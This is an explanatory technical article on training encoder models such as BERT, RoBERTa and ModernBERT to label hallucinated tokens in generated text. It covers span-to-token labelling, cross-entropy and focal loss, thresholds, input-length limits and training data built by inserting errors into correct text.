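# Fine-tuned encoder classifiers for token-level hallucination detection

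## Hallucinated tokens, pretrained encoders and the detection task

A language model hallucinates when it generates fluent text that is false or that the material it was given does not support. Token-level hallucination detection means labelling each token in a text to mark which parts are hallucinated. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit that a language model reads and writes. Many detectors are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a pretrained model, such as BERT, that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) using the text on both sides of it, and does not write text. Fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples of one task, here texts with the hallucinated tokens already marked. The model that wrote the text being checked is called the generator.

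### Unsupported text and false text

The older meaning of "hallucination" comes from machine translation and summarization, where it referred to output that the source text did not support, whether or not it was true. As language models grew more capable, researchers widened the term to include false statements about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces this shift and gives an example where the two meanings conflict. A model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone working on open-domain question answering would call it correct.

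Text can also be unsupported even when it is true and contradicts nothing. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but a summary by a fine-tuned GPT model refers to the "2016 London mayoral election", which is the correct year. The journalist's one-sentence summary also added the year. The GPT summary also mentions a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, so "Goldwin" is both unsupported and false.

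True additions like "2016" were rare in that study. Annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the material that had no basis in the article was also false, so lack of support was a good predictor of falsehood for the summarizers of 2020. Generators with more world knowledge should produce more true additions, and Maynez and colleagues saw this tendency in the pretrained models they tested.

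Researchers still disagree about whether a true addition is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept it if it improves the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise allows that an addition could do so. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for using "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and "factuality" for errors about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues prefer one definition with an adjustable reference. They say a text contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to a stated reference, which may be a document, a database or the world. The definition also needs a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict. Claims that the reference cannot settle count as unknown, not hallucinated. If the article is the only reference, "2016" would probably not count as a hallucination under this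 definition, though it does under the older one. The choice matters in practice because a detector learns whichever definition its training labels follow.

Source-based work also distinguishes hallucinations by where their content comes from. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, who proposed the token-level task for translation and summarization, start from a span: a run of consecutive tokens in the output, possibly just one. The span is hallucinated if the source does not support it. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source are exempt. They then define two types:

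- An extrinsic hallucination is additional content with no clear grounding in the source. In their example, a translation contains "happily" although no word in the original corresponds to it.
- An intrinsic hallucination is incorrect information put together from material that is in the source. The same translation has "Jerry" where it should have "Mike". Another case is "this is a book" for an original that means "this is not a book".

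The types can overlap, and Zhou and colleagues use them only as illustration. Their labels mark whether a token is hallucinated, but not the type. Omissions get no label because there is no token to label. Many later papers instead define a span as intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. For example, a report may put a meeting on Tuesday while the summary says Friday, a day found nowhere in the report. "Friday" is new material, which suggests it is extrinsic under Zhou's wording, but it contradicts the source, so it is intrinsic under the later definition. Counts of the two types from different papers may therefore not match.

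### Why label tokens

A single label for a whole answer is enough to filter out bad answers or rank generators. However, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* when comparing detection benchmarks, it does not show where the error is or how much of the answer it affects. Token labels can be combined into a label for the whole answer, but identifying the faulty words from an answer-level label requires a further step.

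Token-level detection is useful because a faulty answer is usually wrong only in places. In the annotated data of Zhou and colleagues, hallucinated tokens made up 11% and 18% of the output of two translation systems. In the summaries, the share was between 38% and 53% depending on the system, but these were single sentences from older models on a dataset that demands heavy rewording. Longer text is more like the translations. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) observe in *CORTEX* that hallucinations in long answers written from retrieved documents often occupy localized spans. Marking those spans shows a reader or editor what to check without discarding the rest of the answer, which is mostly sound.

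Token labels are also useful in training. Zhou and colleagues trained a translation model partly on machine-made translations, ignoring the tokens that their detector had flagged. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 19.3 to 20.3. An existing method that drops whole suspicious sentences reached 19.9. This fits the view that the correct parts of a partly wrong sentence are worth keeping, but the methods differ in more than granularity, because the existing one picks its sentences by training loss and not by hallucination.

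Annotators find it harder to agree on token labels than on sentence labels. On the translation data, their agreement (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was about 0.67 for whole sentences and 0.56 for tokens.

### Encoders and their pretraining

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are all transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, through an operation called attention. In an encoder, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), every token can attend to every other token at once. Most generators are decoders, in which a token can attend only to the tokens before it, because a model that writes from left to right has not yet produced the later ones. Pretraining needs no human labels because the model learns by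 predicting words in a large body of ordinary text. The three models differ mainly in how they are pretrained.

BERT, built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), learns by filling in blanks. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, and the model has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. The tokens have to be hidden because a network that reads in both directions could otherwise indirectly use a word to predict itself, which would make the task trivial. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special blank symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves 10% unchanged. It varies the replacement because the blank symbol never occurs in the texts the model processes after pretraining. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage really followed another or came from elsewhere. The training text was English Wikipedia and a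 collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total, and the two published sizes have 110 million and 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

RoBERTa is BERT with a better training recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was badly undertrained. They kept the architecture and the blank-filling task, dropped the second task, drew new blanks each time a passage was reused, and increased the batch size from 256 passages to about 8,000. They also increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes and trained for longer. One of their tests, MNLI, is closely related to hallucination because the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The large BERT scored 86.6% and RoBERTa 90.2%. With the new recipe, training on books and Wikipedia alone gave 89.0%, so most of the gain came without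 the added text.

XLNet does away with blanks. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, objected that BERT predicts each hidden word independently of the others. Take "New York is a city" with the first two words hidden. BERT predicts "New" from "is a city" and, separately, "York" from "is a city", so it gets no practice in using one to predict the other. XLNet predicts words one after another, as a generator does, but in a randomly drawn order. If the order is "is", "a", "city", "New", "York", then the model predicts "York" with "New" already known. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and a random order $z$, training maximizes

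$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\left(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_1},\ldots,x_{z_{t-1}}\right)\right]$$

which is the average log-probability of each token given the tokens that precede it in that order. Only the order of prediction changes. The model still knows where each word stands in the sentence, and over many random orders each position gets practice with context from both sides. To keep training manageable, XLNet predicts only about the last sixth of the tokens in each order. On the same text as BERT it scored 88.4% on MNLI, against 87.3% for the best of three BERT variants. With more text it reached 90.8%, barely ahead of RoBERTa.

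All three objectives train the model to recognize which words are likely in a given place. This helps with detection, but a likely word can still be false, and hallucinated words are often likely. Fine-tuning therefore has to teach the model to recognize when a likely word is hallucinated.

### Why context on both sides helps

Some errors become apparent only from later text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, give a sentence about a man who helped a "prominent documentary writer" with a book. Nothing seems wrong until the book's title, *Guantanamo and the Abuse of Presidential Power*, which fits the original wording, "civil rights attorney", much better. A detector that reads only the preceding words would have to judge "documentary writer" without seeing the title. On their dataset, HaDes,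 access to the text on both sides of a token raised the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet by only roughly one to two percentage points.

Results from other tasks support the same conclusion. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma decoders did better on language-understanding tests when fine-tuning let them attend in both directions, even though they were pretrained strictly left to right. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained encoders and decoders on the same data with the same recipe, which earlier comparisons had not done at this scale. On MNLI, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after the decoder was trained further to fill in blanks.

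A detector can also be built from a decoder. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, gave decoders the input several times in a row. From the second copy onwards, every token has the complete text to its left, so the decoder in effect reads both sides. After fine-tuning on four token-labelling tasks, such as finding names and event words, the best decoder averaged an F1 of 83.8 (a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and spurious labels). RoBERTa averaged 78.5 and ModernBERT, a newer encoder, 76.1. The best decoder has seven billion parameters, many times more than either encoder, and none of the four tasks was hallucination detection. Still, the result weakens any claim that encoders are the most accurate token labellers available, though they have a stronger claim to being accurate for their size.

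### Source-based and reference-free detection

In source-based detection, the detector takes the source and the generated text as input and classifies each generated token as supported or unsupported by the source. The source may be an article, a set of retrieved passages or the output of a software tool. The task is to compare the two texts, which together contain all the information needed to classify each token.

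In reference-free detection, the detector has only the generated text, so it must rely on contradictions within that text and on what the encoder learned about the world in pretraining. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the token-level version of this task, argue that many applications have no alternative. A chatbot or autocomplete system often has no document to check against, and finding one may be as hard as writing a correct answer.

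These are separate tasks, and the correct label for a token can differ between them. A source-based detector given the article about Goldsmith should mark "2016", but a reference-free detector that looks for false statements should not. When a summary repeats a mistake in its source, only the reference-free detector should mark the mistake. An encoder's accuracy on one task therefore can't be used to predict its accuracy on the other.

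### Trained encoders and uncertainty-based methods

The main alternatives to trained encoders are uncertainty-based methods, which score text by the generator's uncertainty when producing it. Some use the probabilities the generator assigned to its own tokens. Others sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. These methods assume that a hallucinating model will tend to spread its probability over several options or give a different answer each time. Uncertainty is only indirect evidence of hallucination, since a generator can assign high probability to a false answer or repeat it consistently.

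A fine-tuned encoder needs many labelled examples, but once trained it works on text alone, so it can check the output of a closed commercial model or of a generator that no longer exists. An uncertainty-based method needs few labels or none, usually just enough to set the threshold above which a score counts as a hallucination, but it needs access to the generator. Token probabilities are available only if the model's owner exposes them. Repeated sampling works on closed models but multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Belikova and Rykov observe that more supervision often improves accuracy on data like the training data, while making a detector less portable to other models, subject areas and definitions of hallucination.

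## How an encoder assigns a hallucination label to each token

A fine-tuned encoder detects hallucinations by token classification. A small output layer turns each token's vector into a probability that the token is hallucinated. For example, according to the source text, a bridge opened in 1932 and is 503 metres long. If the generated answer is "The bridge opened in 1936 and is 503 metres long," the detector should mark only "1936" as hallucinated.

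### Joining source, question and answer

A source-based detector reads the source, question and answer as one sequence. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes an open-source detector that takes them in that order, with a separator marker between the parts. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tried several orders for a competition on finding hallucinated spans and got better results with the question first. A reference-free detector uses the same design without the source.

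Joining the texts lets the encoder use attention to draw on "1932" in the source when it computes the vector for "1936" in the answer, so the vector can reflect the mismatch. If the encoder processed the source and the answer separately, the answer's vectors would contain no information from the source, and a later component would have to compare the two.

The encoder's tokenizer then splits the sequence into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. Tokenizers vary between encoders, so the same answer may have ten tokens for one encoder and thirteen for another.

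### Mapping annotated spans onto tokens

Annotators usually mark spans of characters, but the encoder is trained on one label per token. In the bridge answer, the marked span "1936" covers characters 21 to 24, counting from zero. The tokenizer records where each token starts and ends in the original text, so a short program can convert the span into token labels. A token that overlaps the span gets the label 1 (hallucinated), and every other answer token gets 0 (sound).

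Words that the tokenizer splits need a further rule. Suppose it breaks "1936" into "19" and "36". *Code To Align Annotations With Huggingface Tokenizers*, by the annotation company LightTag, labels every piece inside the span, so both pieces get a 1. Hugging Face's *Token classification*, a guide to a widely used software library, instead labels only the first piece of each word and gives the others the value −100, which the loss function ignores. Each word then counts once in training, however many pieces it has.

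Labelling only "19" can work here even though the correct year starts with the same two digits. The encoder uses context from both directions, so the vector for "19" also depends on the "36" that follows.

Tokens also limit how precisely a detector can mark an error. If an annotator marks only the final digit of "1936" and the tokenizer treats the year as one token, the whole year gets the label.

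The source and question need no labels. *Training Your Own Model*, KR Labs' guide to its detector LettuceDetect, gives all their tokens the value −100 as well. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, do the same in a detector for long documents. They argue that the detector would otherwise use capacity learning to label the evidence and might pick up accidental patterns in the source texts. Another reason is that the source is usually much longer than the answer. If its tokens counted as sound, they would make up most of the loss, and the detector would learn very little from them.

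### From vectors to probabilities and a loss

For token $i$ the encoder produces a vector $h_i$, and the output layer computes

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with two rows and $b$ is a pair of numbers, both learned in training. $W h_i + b$ gives two scores, known as logits, one for "sound" and one for "hallucinated". The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the two, which yields two probabilities that add up to 1. Kobus and colleagues put a linear layer of this kind on XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Its vectors have 1,024 entries, so a two-label layer has only 2,050 parameters, and nearly all of the comparison between source and answer has to happen inside the encoder.

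Suppose that, partway through training, the detector gives "1936" a logit of −0.4 for sound and 1.1 for hallucinated. The probability that it is hallucinated is then

$$\frac{e^{1.1}}{e^{-0.4}+e^{1.1}} = \frac{3.00}{0.67+3.00} \approx 0.82$$

The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector assigned to the correct label. For "1936" that is $-\ln 0.82$, or 0.20. For "503" the correct label is "sound", which has a probability of 0.95, so the loss is 0.05.

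| Answer token | Correct label | Logit for sound | Logit for hallucinated | Probability of hallucination | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | hallucinated | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 503 | sound | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If "503" had in fact been wrong, the same logits would have cost the detector a loss of about 3. Cross-entropy, the name for this loss, penalizes confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones. Over a set $A$ of labelled answer tokens with correct labels $y_i$, it is the average

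$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss. Unless the developers freeze the encoder, training changes its layers as well as the output layer. This also changes how the encoder processes the source, because the answer tokens' vectors depend on the source tokens through attention, even though the source tokens have no loss of their own.

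The output layer can start with weights learned on a related task instead of random ones. In *Luna*, Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) started with a version of DeBERTa, another encoder in the BERT family, that had already been trained on the sentence-comparison task that MNLI tests. They kept its three-way output layer and trained it to give supported tokens a high probability of "follows" and hallucinated tokens a high probability of "contradicts". In use, the probability of "follows" is the support score. LettuceDetect skips the sentence-comparison training.

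### Why rare positives cause trouble

Most tokens in most answers are not hallucinated, so a detector can reduce its loss considerably without finding any hallucinations. Suppose 5% of the answer tokens in the training data are hallucinated. A detector that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives every token 0.05 instead, its loss falls to 0.20, but it still cannot distinguish hallucinated tokens from the rest, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it would mark no tokens as hallucinated.

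One common remedy is to give hallucinated tokens more weight in the loss, but this distorts the predicted probabilities. If an error on a hallucinated token counts five times as much, the loss is lowest when a token with a true 30% chance of being hallucinated gets a probability of 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector then marks the token as hallucinated even though it probably is not.

Focal loss instead shrinks the loss on tokens that the detector already classifies well. It multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p_{i,y_i})^\gamma$, where a larger $\gamma$ strengthens the effect. In the bridge example, "1936" contributes about four times as much as "503" to the ordinary loss, and about 60 times as much to the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$. Sound tokens that are easy to classify, which are the great majority, lose nearly all their influence.

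Liu, He and colleagues tried both remedies on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model answers in which people marked the hallucinated spans. Focal loss and heavy weighting raised recall (the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector marks) but sharply lowered precision (the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated). Plain cross-entropy gave the best balance between the two. They give no figures for these effects, and they tested only heavy weights, so a mild weight might still help.

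The share of hallucinated answers in the training data also matters. In RAGTruth, 43% of answers contain a hallucination. In some question-answering datasets, 89% to 100% do, and adding these datasets made the detector mark too much text as hallucinated and lowered its overall score. The detector evidently learns how common hallucinations are in its training data as well as what they look like, and this affects how much it marks in new text.

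### Thresholds and spans

At inference, a threshold turns each token's probability of being hallucinated into a label. LettuceDetect marks a token as hallucinated when this probability exceeds 0.5. HaluGate, a detector with the same design that the open-source project vLLM built to check answers against tool output, has a default threshold of 0.8. Kobus and colleagues found that their detector was generally under-confident, and lowering the threshold below 0.5 improved the overlap between its spans and the annotators'. The choice depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed errors. Developers can change the threshold at any time without retraining, so it is a less drastic way to handle rare positives than changing the loss.

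The program then merges neighbouring marked tokens into spans and uses the recorded token positions to find where each span starts and ends in the text. At any of these thresholds, the bridge answer has one span, characters 21 to 24. Suppose the answer had said "May 1936", with a probability of 0.6 for "May" and 0.82 for "1936". A threshold of 0.5 would give the span "May 1936", and a threshold of 0.8 would give only "1936".

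Merging tokens into spans can go wrong because the output layer classifies each token separately. If three consecutive tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the detector reports two spans where a person would probably mark one. Two separate but adjacent errors, on the other hand, become a single span. A third label for the first token of each span would keep them apart. *CoLMLM Fact Span Annotator*, a published model for marking factual spans, has such a label, but most hallucination detectors use only two labels.

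### Classifying a span that is already given

A simpler version of the task supplies the span and asks only whether it is hallucinated. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used this version for HaDes, their reference-free dataset. If the span runs from token $s$ to token $t$, the detector first combines the vectors of those tokens into one by max pooling:

$$w = \mathrm{maxpool}(h_s,\ldots,h_t)$$

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each position. For example, the vectors (0.2, −1.0, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) become (0.5, 0.3, 0.7). The result has the same length whether the span has one token or six. A small two-layer network with a tanh function then maps $w$ to "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated", and training again minimizes cross-entropy.

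Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared several configurations on BERT, including average pooling instead of max pooling. The best one on their validation data froze the encoder's body and trained only the small new network. For BERT large, that means adjusting roughly half a million parameters and leaving some 335 million unchanged. Because the encoder was frozen, they could use a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.005, 500 times LettuceDetect's, which would normally damage a pretrained encoder.

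A frozen encoder keeps its general knowledge of language, which helps when there are few labelled examples. HaDes, for instance, has fewer than 9,000 for training. However, a frozen encoder cannot learn new ways of comparing tokens. This may matter less when there is no source text to compare the answer with.

Pooling is now also used to classify spans that a token classifier has found. KR Labs' *lettucedect v2 taxonomy head* averages the vectors of the tokens in each span and assigns the span a type, such as a contradiction about a number. vLLM also separated finding spans from classifying them, after a single model that assigned one of five labels to each token reached an F1 of only 21.7%. Its HaluGate detector now uses two labels to find spans, then passes each span to another classifier, which decides whether the source contradicts the span, supports it or does neither. HaluGate discards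 supported spans as false alarms.

### Adding a masked-word loss

Fine-tuning on hallucination labels alone gives the encoder a narrow signal of one binary answer per token. Zhou and colleagues added the fill-in-the-blank task from pretraining as a second objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mlm}}$ is the loss for predicting masked words, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. $\alpha$ was set to 0.6 for translation and 0.5 for summarization, based on the relative sizes of the two losses. Half of the tokens were candidates for masking, compared with 15% in BERT's pretraining.

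The second task needs its own batches because the input for the hallucination loss contains an output with errors. For the masked-word loss, Zhou and colleagues paired the source with the correct output only. In the bridge example, such a batch might hide "1932" in a correct answer, and the encoder could recover the year by attending to the source, which is close to the skill it needs for detection. They left out the erroneous text because a version of the answer with "1936" in the same input could mislead the encoder.

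Zhou and colleagues report that the extra loss improved their detector's predictions. LettuceDetect and the detector of Liu, He and colleagues train on the token labels alone. Both had annotated data from real generators, while Zhou and colleagues had only artificial errors to train on, so the extra loss may have helped their detector more than it would have helped the other two.

### The 512-token limit and truncated sources

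BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens because they learn a separate vector for each input position and have none for later positions. The source, question and answer together must fit within that limit. Kobus and colleagues split Wikipedia into passages of 312 tokens and could give XLM-RoBERTa, which has the same limit, only the best match for each question. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, the large language model they tested on the same task, up to 23 passages. They list using a single passage as a limitation, since the relevant facts may be spread over several.

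The simplest way to handle a source that is too long is to cut it off, but this may make the training labels wrong. Suppose the bridge's length appears at token 700 of the source and the detector receives only the first 400 tokens. The annotator read the whole source and labelled "503" as sound. Nothing in the remaining text supports the number, so this example trains the detector to accept unsupported figures. The label for "1936" stays correct after a cut, but if the cut removes the sentence about the opening, the detector can't learn from this example that a conflicting date is a sign of hallucination. When the detector is in use, it has no basis for judging claims about the part of the source that was cut.

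Liu, He and colleagues measured the effect of truncation with 337 answers about documents averaging 17,500 tokens. A detector limited to 8,000 tokens truncated 95% of the examples and found 6% of the hallucinations. Their own detector, which accepts 32,000 tokens, found 55%. Truncation mainly caused missed hallucinations in this test, rather than false alarms. A language model had inserted the hallucinations on instruction, so the size of the gap may differ for natural errors.

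Belyi and colleagues avoid truncation by splitting the source into windows. Each window contains one part of the source plus the full question and answer. If the limit is 512 tokens and the question and answer take up 212, each window has room for 300 tokens of source, and an 8,000-token source needs 27 windows. The detector processes every window and gives each answer token its highest support score from any window.

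Token scores allow different windows to support different parts of an answer. In one example about Washington, D.C., the first window confirms that the city is the capital of the United States, and the third confirms that it was founded in 1791. No single window supports the full answer, so a detector that gave one verdict per window would reject it every time.

The training labels also have to change from window to window. In Luna's training data, a language model listed which source sentences supported each sentence of the answer, so Belyi and colleagues could recompute the labels for each window and count a token as supported only if that window contained its evidence. Recomputing the labels removes the faulty ones that truncation creates, but it requires annotations that point to the evidence, and most datasets only mark the errors.

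Liu, He and colleagues object that windows fail when the evidence for a claim spans several sections or depends on the structure of the whole document. Taking the highest score also lets support in one window outweigh a contradiction in another. For example, if a report gives a date on page 2 and corrects it on page 40, an answer that repeats the old date isn't flagged.

### ModernBERT and mmBERT

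Newer encoders reduce the need for these workarounds. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BERT. It has two versions, with 149 million and 395 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text and code.

Long inputs are difficult mainly because of the computation attention requires. If every token attends to every other, an input 16 times as long requires 256 times as many comparisons. ModernBERT uses this global attention only in every third layer. In the other, local layers, each token attends only to tokens within a 128-token window. For an input of 8,192 tokens, a local layer makes 1/64 as many comparisons as a global one, so the model makes about a third as many as it would if every layer were global. Warner and colleagues report that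 ModernBERT processes inputs of this length almost twice as fast as earlier encoders.

This design affects how a detector can use the source. If "1932" is 3,000 tokens away from "1936", the local layers cannot connect them directly. These layers can encode what each year refers to from the nearby words, and the global layers then have to link the two.

ModernBERT also replaces BERT's position vectors with rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. This makes it easier to extend the input length late in training. Warner and colleagues first trained on 1.7 trillion tokens in passages of 1,024 tokens, then adjusted the embeddings in the global layers and trained on another 300 billion tokens in passages of up to 8,192.

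Liu, He and colleagues put typical contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and some regulatory filings at over 100,000. They extended a ModernBERT-style encoder to 32,000 tokens and found that ordinary masked-word training on long texts made it rely on nearby words. When it had to recover a word from an earlier mention, its accuracy dropped sharply once the mention was more than 1,000 tokens away. To make the encoder look further back, they then masked words that had also appeared much earlier in the text, and they penalized changes to its most important parameters. Recovery became reliable up to about 2,000 tokens but remained poor at 4,000 and beyond. An encoder may therefore fail to compare an answer with distant evidence even when both fit within its input limit.

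ModernBERT's ability to use long inputs does not automatically carry over to other languages. On a Portuguese search task in *moBERTo* (2026), the smaller ModernBERT's score fell from 0.41 with 512 tokens of each document to 0.29 with 8,192. A version further pretrained on Portuguese scored 0.58 with 512 tokens and 0.62 with 8,192, even though that pretraining used passages of only 1,024 tokens. The model seems to have been able to handle long inputs already, but it needed to know the language to use that ability.

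Multilingual detectors can now be built on mmBERT (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which keeps ModernBERT's architecture and 8,192-token limit but uses a tokenizer that covers many scripts. It was trained on 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Training started with 60 languages, expanded to 110, and added the remaining 1,700 or so only in the last 100 billion tokens, to avoid repeating the same scarce texts too many times. The base model has 307 million parameters, 110 million of them outside the vocabulary table, which is the same number as in the smaller ModernBERT.

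The multilingual coverage slightly reduces accuracy in English. On MNLI, mmBERT scored 87.7% and ModernBERT 88.8%. On a multilingual version of the test, mmBERT scored 77.1%, compared with 74.6% for the equivalently sized XLM-RoBERTa, which had been the standard multilingual encoder since 2019.

### LettuceDetect's training recipe

Kovács and Recski fine-tuned both sizes of ModernBERT on RAGTruth. The inputs have a median length of 741 tokens and a maximum of 2,632, so more than half would not have fitted into BERT. They set the maximum length to 4,096 tokens, half of what ModernBERT allows, which was enough to avoid cutting any example. The rest of the recipe is short:

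- The optimizer is AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01 (a mild pull of the parameters towards zero).
- Training runs for 6 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 8 examples.
- The final model is the saved version with the best token-level F1.

All of this ran on a single A100 graphics card. RAGTruth records the type of error in each span, but Kovács and Recski ignored the types and trained on two labels. The larger model outperformed earlier encoder-based detectors on RAGTruth.

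Other groups have adopted the recipe. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, used the same learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of epochs to train ModernBERT and mmBERT on a new dataset in 14 languages. They added mmBERT because ModernBERT was pretrained mainly on English, though its tokenizer can represent fragments of other languages. KR Labs has since released a second version of LettuceDetect with mmBERT as its span detector.

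## Training labels made by inserting errors into correct text

One way to get training labels for a detector is to insert errors into correct text. The program that inserts the errors can work out where they are, so nobody has to look for them. Annotators can instead mark errors in model output, but *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between generators and are expensive to annotate.

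### Masking and refilling a correct sentence

Zhou and colleagues had no labelled training data when they proposed the token-level task, so they made their own from ordinary translation and summarization datasets. Each item in such a dataset pairs a source with a correct target, such as a human translation. Their method turns the target into a partly wrong version in three steps:

1. A program damages the target. It blanks out some words, swaps others for random words and inserts a few extra blanks. For translation, it draws the share of blanked words for each sentence at random between 0 and 60%, and the share of swapped words between 0 and 30%. The upper limits for summaries are 40% and 20%.
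2. BART, a pretrained model that restores damaged text, turns the result into a fluent sentence. BART does not receive the source, so it has to invent whatever the remaining words do not reveal.
3. Another program finds the smallest set of edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions of single tokens) that would turn BART's sentence back into the target. The size of this set is called the edit distance. Tokens that the edits delete or replace get the label 1, and all others get 0.

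Suppose the target is "The bridge opened in 1932 and is 503 metres long." The damaged version is "The ___ opened in ___ and is ___ 503 metres long," and BART returns "The crossing opened in 1936 and is almost 503 metres long." Three edits restore the target:

| Token in BART's sentence | Edit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| crossing | replace with "bridge" | 1 |
| 1936 | replace with "1932" | 1 |
| almost | delete | 1 |
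| all others | none | 0 |

The labels for "1936" and "almost" are right, but "crossing" is a fair paraphrase and should be labeled 0. The rule can also miss real errors. If BART drops the "not" from "this is not a book", the only edit is an insertion, so every token of "this is a book" gets a 0, even though Zhou and colleagues use this sentence as an example of a hallucination in their definition. They accept that edit distance sometimes gives wrong labels but argue that the labels are good enough for training.

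The method also assumes that the source supports everything in the target, which is not always true in XSum, the BBC summarization dataset. For example, the journalist's summary of the Goldsmith article added the year 2016, and the method labels such a token 0 whenever BART leaves it in place.

### Stopping the detector from copying the comparison

During training, the encoder's input contained the source, the correct target and BART's version of the target. The target is not available when the detector is in use, but leaving it out of training altogether made the summarization detector much worse. Including it, however, lets the encoder reproduce the labels by comparing BART's version with the target, as the labelling program did, without learning to use the source.

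One remedy was to randomly delete 50% of the target's tokens from the input for summarization and 30% for translation, so that the encoder had to use the source where target tokens were missing.

The other method was to start from a paraphrase. For translation, Zhou and colleagues ran the source through a translation system and inserted errors into its output instead of into the human translation. Say the human translation is "The bridge opened in 1932" and the system's is "The bridge was inaugurated in 1932", which BART changes to "The bridge was inaugurated in 1936." The labels come from comparing the system's sentence with BART's, so only "1936" is labeled 1. But the encoder's input contains the human translation, which also differs from BART's sentence at "was inaugurated", so the encoder can no longer get the right labels just by looking for differences.

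Paraphrasing raised the F1 on one translation system from 63.7 to 65.8, with precision rising from 58% to 64% and recall falling from 70% to 67%. For summaries, it lowered F1 from 61.7 to 38.2 when the paraphrases came from a summarizer that writes its own sentences, and to 43.6 when they came from one that copies sentences from the article. Zhou and colleagues attribute the first drop to the summarizer's own hallucinations, which enter the training data as supposedly correct text. Copied sentences differ too much from the test summaries. For summarization, the researchers therefore kept the original targets and relied on deleting tokens.

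### Accuracy on human-labelled output

For translation, the test material was 250 Chinese sentences from patents and COVID-19 texts, which a standard transformer and the pretrained model mBART had translated into English. Three bilingual annotators marked the hallucinated tokens, and the majority decided each label. Under the guidelines, they were to mark as few words as possible. For example, if the correct translation is "John likes Mary, but Mary does not like John" and the system outputs "John likes Mary, and Mary likes John", they should mark only "and" and the second "likes". For summarization, Zhou and colleagues reused the annotations that Maynez and colleagues had collected for four summarizers.

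Three simple methods serve as baselines for the detector. The alignment method links words in the output to words in the source and marks any output word without a link. The overlap method marks output words that do not appear in the source, using an automatically built dictionary for translation. The synonym method works like the overlap method but also accepts synonyms, and it applies only when the source and output are in the same language. The table gives the F1 of each method, and the last column gives the score of a detector that marks every token.

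| Output checked | Alignment | Overlap | Synonyms | Trained detector | Marking every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, transformer | 29.5 | 9.1 | – | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| Translation, mBART | 9.9 | 3.2 | – | 41.9 | 20.0 |
| Summaries, PtGen | 38.9 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 37.9 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 34.5 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
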